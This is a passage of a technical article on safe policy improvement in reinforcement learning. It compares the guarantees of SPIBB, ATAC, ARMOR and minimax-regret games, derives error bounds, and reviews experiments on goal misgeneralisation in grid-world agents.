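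In randomly generated environments with 50 states, the benefit of SPIBB depended on the quality of the old policy. When the old policy was poor, ordinary learning improved on it safely, and SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. When the old policy was nearly optimal, every method except SPIBB had bad worst-case runs. SPIBB also worked with a neural network that steered a simulated helicopter. It improved on the old policy on average, while the same network without the constraint did worse than the old policy. SPIBB improved the worst 10% of runs as well, but only with a threshold of at least 8.

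A hard threshold of 20 observations treats an action with 19 quite differently from one with 20. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) reports that a softer version of the rule improved safety and average return at a threshold of 10.

### Pessimism relative to the old policy

Counting works poorly when states are camera images or joint angles, because the same state hardly ever occurs twice. ATAC (Adversarially Trained Actor Critic) replaces the counts with an adversary. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy, the actor, against a critic $f(s,a)$ that predicts the return after action $a$ in state $s$. The critic looks for predictions that fit the record but make the new policy look as bad as possible compared with the policy $\mu$ that collected the data. The actor then maximises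 its score under that critic:

$$\hat\pi\in\arg\max_\pi L(\pi,f^\pi),\qquad f^\pi\in\arg\min_f\ L(\pi,f)+\beta E(\pi,f)$$

$$L(\pi,f)=\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[f(s,\pi)-f(s,a)\big]$$

$L$ is the critic's estimate of how much better the new policy's actions are than the recorded ones. $E$ is the mean squared error of the predictions against the recorded rewards and transitions, and $\beta\ge0$ is the weight on $E$.

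Cheng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the solution is at least as good as $\mu$ for every $\beta$. Suppose the critic is able to represent the true returns $Q^\pi$ of every policy. These have $E=0$, and a standard identity gives $L(\pi,Q^\pi)=(1-\gamma)(J(\pi)-J(\mu))$, where $J$ is the true return. The critic minimises $L+\beta E$, so its total is no higher than this, and since $E$ is never negative,

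$$L(\pi,f^\pi)\ \le\ (1-\gamma)\big(J(\pi)-J(\mu)\big)$$

The actor therefore maximises a lower bound on its true improvement. If the actor can also imitate $\mu$ exactly, it can achieve $L=0$, because imitating $\mu$ makes the two terms in $L$ cancel for every critic. So its best score is at least zero, and its true improvement is too.

This matters because nobody can tune $\beta$ reliably without trying policies out. At $\beta=0$ the critic ignores the rewards and the actor mostly imitates the old policy. If the assumptions hold, a user can start there and gradually raise $\beta$ during use without doing worse than the old policy. In one test, ATAC improved on the old policy for $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10, while a method that was pessimistic about the return itself did so only in a narrow range. Cheng and colleagues also report that ATAC consistently beat leading methods on a range of continuous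 control tasks in D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data. *Optimization Solution Functions as Deterministic Policies for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same game for policies that choose each action by solving an optimisation problem.

ATAC promises to match only the policy that collected the data. Bhardwaj, Xie and Boots (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend the promise to any reference policy with a method called ARMOR. Its adversary is a learned model of the environment, and *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives its objective as

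$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{M\in\mathcal M_\alpha}\ J_M(\pi)-J_M(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\mathcal M_\alpha$ is the set of models that fit the data closely enough. This is essentially the game of Petrik and colleagues, with neural networks in place of tables of probabilities.

The reference policy may even take actions that are not in the record. If the reference robot always enters a corridor that nobody has recorded, the plausible models give very different predictions of what is there. But a new policy that enters the corridor and behaves in the same way gets the same return as the reference in each model, so the agent can keep this behaviour and improve elsewhere. The guarantee holds only if some model in the set is correct and the agent can represent the reference policy. *ARMOR* (2022), an earlier paper on the method, points out that its improvement guarantee also avoids an error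 term of order $1/\sqrt N$ that appears in ATAC's guarantee, where $N$ is the number of recorded transitions. In experiments by Bhardwaj and colleagues, ARMOR was competitive with the leading methods and improved on its reference policy in a range of settings.

### Three different promises

The guarantees sound similar but protect different things.

| Method | Promise | Where it holds | Main conditions |
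|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | Regret is at most $W$ | Every level in the family | Exact equilibrium |
| Refined game | Regret does not change | Each covered level | Exact freezing of actions |
| Refined game | The worst regret does not rise | Uncovered levels, taken together | Exact equilibrium |
| Robust baseline regret, ARMOR | Return does not fall below the old policy's | Every plausible model | True model in the set, exact solution |
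| ATAC | Return does not fall below that of the policy behind the data | The true environment | Unlimited data, a critic able to represent the true returns |

Minimax regret alone allows a policy to get much worse on a level, as long as its regret there stays below $W$. The refined game rules this out on covered levels, but it limits only the maximum regret across uncovered levels, so regret on one of them can rise from 0 to 0.175, as in the six-level game. The comparison with the old policy is the strictest of the three because it rules out any loss in any plausible model.

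This strictness can prevent useful changes. In the six-level game, the two levels that share observation $x$ have regrets of $0.2p$ and $1.4(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of action A. Changing $p$ in either direction raises the regret on one of them. The same is true on $y$ and $z$, so a policy that must do no worse on any of the six levels cannot change. If it starts with $p=\tfrac27$ on $x$, it keeps a regret of 1.0 that the refined game would reduce to 0.175.

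The appropriate guarantee depends on what the set represents. In the offline methods, only one of the plausible models is true, and the user wants to avoid a loss whichever one it is. A family of levels contains many environments that the agent may actually meet, so accepting a small loss on some of them can be reasonable if it makes the worst case much better.

### What an error in one round costs

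The refined game's guarantee assumes an exact equilibrium, which training never reaches. Suppose instead that neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy alone. With $\pi$ as the old policy, $\pi'$ as the new one, $\Lambda'$ as the adversary's distribution and all maxima over the uncovered levels,

$$\begin{aligned}\max_\theta\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi')&\le\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda'}[\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi')]+\varepsilon\\&\le\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda'}[\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi)]+2\varepsilon\\&\le\max_\theta\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi)+2\varepsilon\end{aligned}$$

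These three comparisons are the same as in the exact game of Beukman and colleagues, except that the adversary could now gain up to $\varepsilon$ by switching to the worst level, and the agent could gain up to $\varepsilon$ by switching back to $\pi$.

The worst regret can rise by the full $2\varepsilon$ that the bound allows. Suppose there are two uncovered levels, and the old policy has a regret of 0.30 on both. The new policy has a regret of 0.34 on one and 0.30 on the other, and the agent can choose only these two policies and their mixtures. If the adversary plays each level half the time, the new policy's average regret is 0.32. The adversary could gain 0.02 by always playing the worse level, and the agent could gain 0.02 by returning to the old policy, so $\varepsilon=0.02$. The worst regret has risen from 0.30 to 0.34, an increase of $2\varepsilon$.

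Covered levels have a separate source of error. Exact freezing leaves their regret unchanged, but a single network with a mask can shift it. If each round changes the regret on any covered level by at most $\delta$, then after $k$ rounds

$$|\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi_k)-\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi_0)|\le\sum_{i=1}^{k}|\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi_i)-\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi_{i-1})|\le k\delta$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy when the level was first covered. A level that stays uncovered for the first $m$ of $k$ refined rounds and is then covered can accumulate both kinds of error, so its regret is at most $R+2m\varepsilon+(k-m)\delta$, where $R$ is the worst regret on uncovered levels at the start.

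Consider four rounds, as in ReMiDi's maze experiments, with $\varepsilon=0.02$ and $\delta=0.05$. Suppose the first round ends exactly at equilibrium, with a regret of 1.0 in both T-mazes and at most 0.30 elsewhere. The table gives the highest regret the bounds allow.

| Levels | After round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-mazes, in the first adversary's support | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
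| In the second adversary's support | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Uncovered throughout | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

In the T-maze row, the policy drifts slowly at the junction. If each round adds 2.5 percentage points to the probability of a left turn, the agent eventually turns left 57.5% of the time, and its regret in the right T-maze is exactly 1.15. By the earlier bound on lost return, keeping the KL divergence at the junction below 0.00125 in each round would be enough to ensure $\delta=0.05$. Measuring every round's change from the original policy would keep the total shift within $\delta$, as with the tolerances in lexicographic learning.

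Regret on a particular uncovered level can still change by far more than $2\varepsilon$, much as a small tolerance at an early stage of lexicographic optimisation can greatly affect later stages.

### What the guarantee achieves in trained agents

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether a guarantee about worst-case regret is useful when training only approximates it. They studied goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues something other than the intended goal, such as a mouse that runs to the corner where the cheese usually is instead of to the cheese. Going to the corner is the mouse's proxy goal, and distinguishing levels are those where the proxy goal and the true goal require different behaviour.

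If returns lie between 0 and 1 and 1% of training levels are distinguishing, this mouse loses at most 0.01 in average return, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average return may produce such a mouse. A minimax regret policy avoids this problem if the agent can see the whole level, because one policy can then be optimal on every level. In that case $W=0$, and a policy within $\varepsilon$ of minimax regret falls at most $\varepsilon$ short of the optimal return on every level, however rare.

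The experiments used three grid worlds. In one, the cheese is usually in the corner. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or the dish. In the third, the mouse needs keys to open chests. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that has learned to value keys for their own sake wastes time collecting them. The generator produced distinguishing levels at rates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents with domain randomisation, PLR⊥ and ACCEL for the same number of steps, then measured their return on 256 distinguishing levels.

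Domain randomisation needed about 10% distinguishing levels to learn the right goal in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. Below those shares, agents still did well on ordinary levels and reached the proxy goal on distinguishing ones, so they had learned the wrong goal rather than failed to learn. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero.

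That last result is impressive because the generator supplied so few useful levels. The listed settings imply that it produced about 16 distinguishing levels in an entire ACCEL run at the lowest share in the corner and dish tasks. ACCEL could keep those with high regret and fill its buffer with edited copies. By contrast, training for the worst-case return produced no capable agents, because its adversary could choose impossible mazes.

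These tasks do not test irreducible regret, because the agent sees the whole maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues address partial observation only in theory, through the extra term in their bound. So the experiments are good evidence for minimax regret when one policy can do well in every environment, but they do not show how much a refined game would add when no single policy can.

### Where the guarantees stop

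Every guarantee depends on the set of levels or models that the designers assumed. When the share of distinguishing levels was 0%, PLR⊥ had none to learn from. ACCEL solved this case only in a variant whose edits could create distinguishing levels, for example by moving the cheese. The offline methods also depend on the assumed set, since the new policy can be worse than the old one if the true model is outside the plausible set.

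Making the set larger is a remedy with drawbacks. Adding T-mazes to a family of ordinary mazes raises $W$ from 0 to 1.0, and the guarantee then permits failure in the mazes it used to protect. In the offline methods, a larger set of plausible models leaves less room for improvement. For an environment with 25 states and 4 actions, the error function of Petrik and colleagues requires about 5,000 observations of an action in a state to bring $e(x,a)$ down to 0.1 with 95% confidence. With 12 observations or fewer, $e(x,a)$ exceeds 2, the largest possible difference between two probability distributions on this measure, so it rules out no models. Laroche and colleagues report that this happened for some action in each of their experiments.

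If the regret estimate is off by at most $\kappa$ for any policy on any uncovered level, the bound for one round rises by $2\kappa$ to $2\varepsilon+2\kappa$, because the estimate can understate the new policy's regret by $\kappa$ and overstate the old one's by $\kappa$. With maximum Monte Carlo, $\kappa$ can reach about 0.9 even on ordinary mazes, if the agent has never solved them. The bound then allows regret to increase by 1.8, more than the total regret possible in such a maze. In the key task, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it estimated the best return from the highest one seen so far. High returns rarely occur by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimate missed the levels that the agent most needed.

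Unfinished training makes $\varepsilon$ large, and its size is hard to measure. To measure how much the agent could gain, we have to train another policy to convergence to find the best reply to the adversary's distribution. Measuring the adversary's possible gain requires the true regret on every uncovered level.

Under exact freezing, errors in later rounds do not affect covered levels, but the freeze also preserves any mistakes from earlier rounds.
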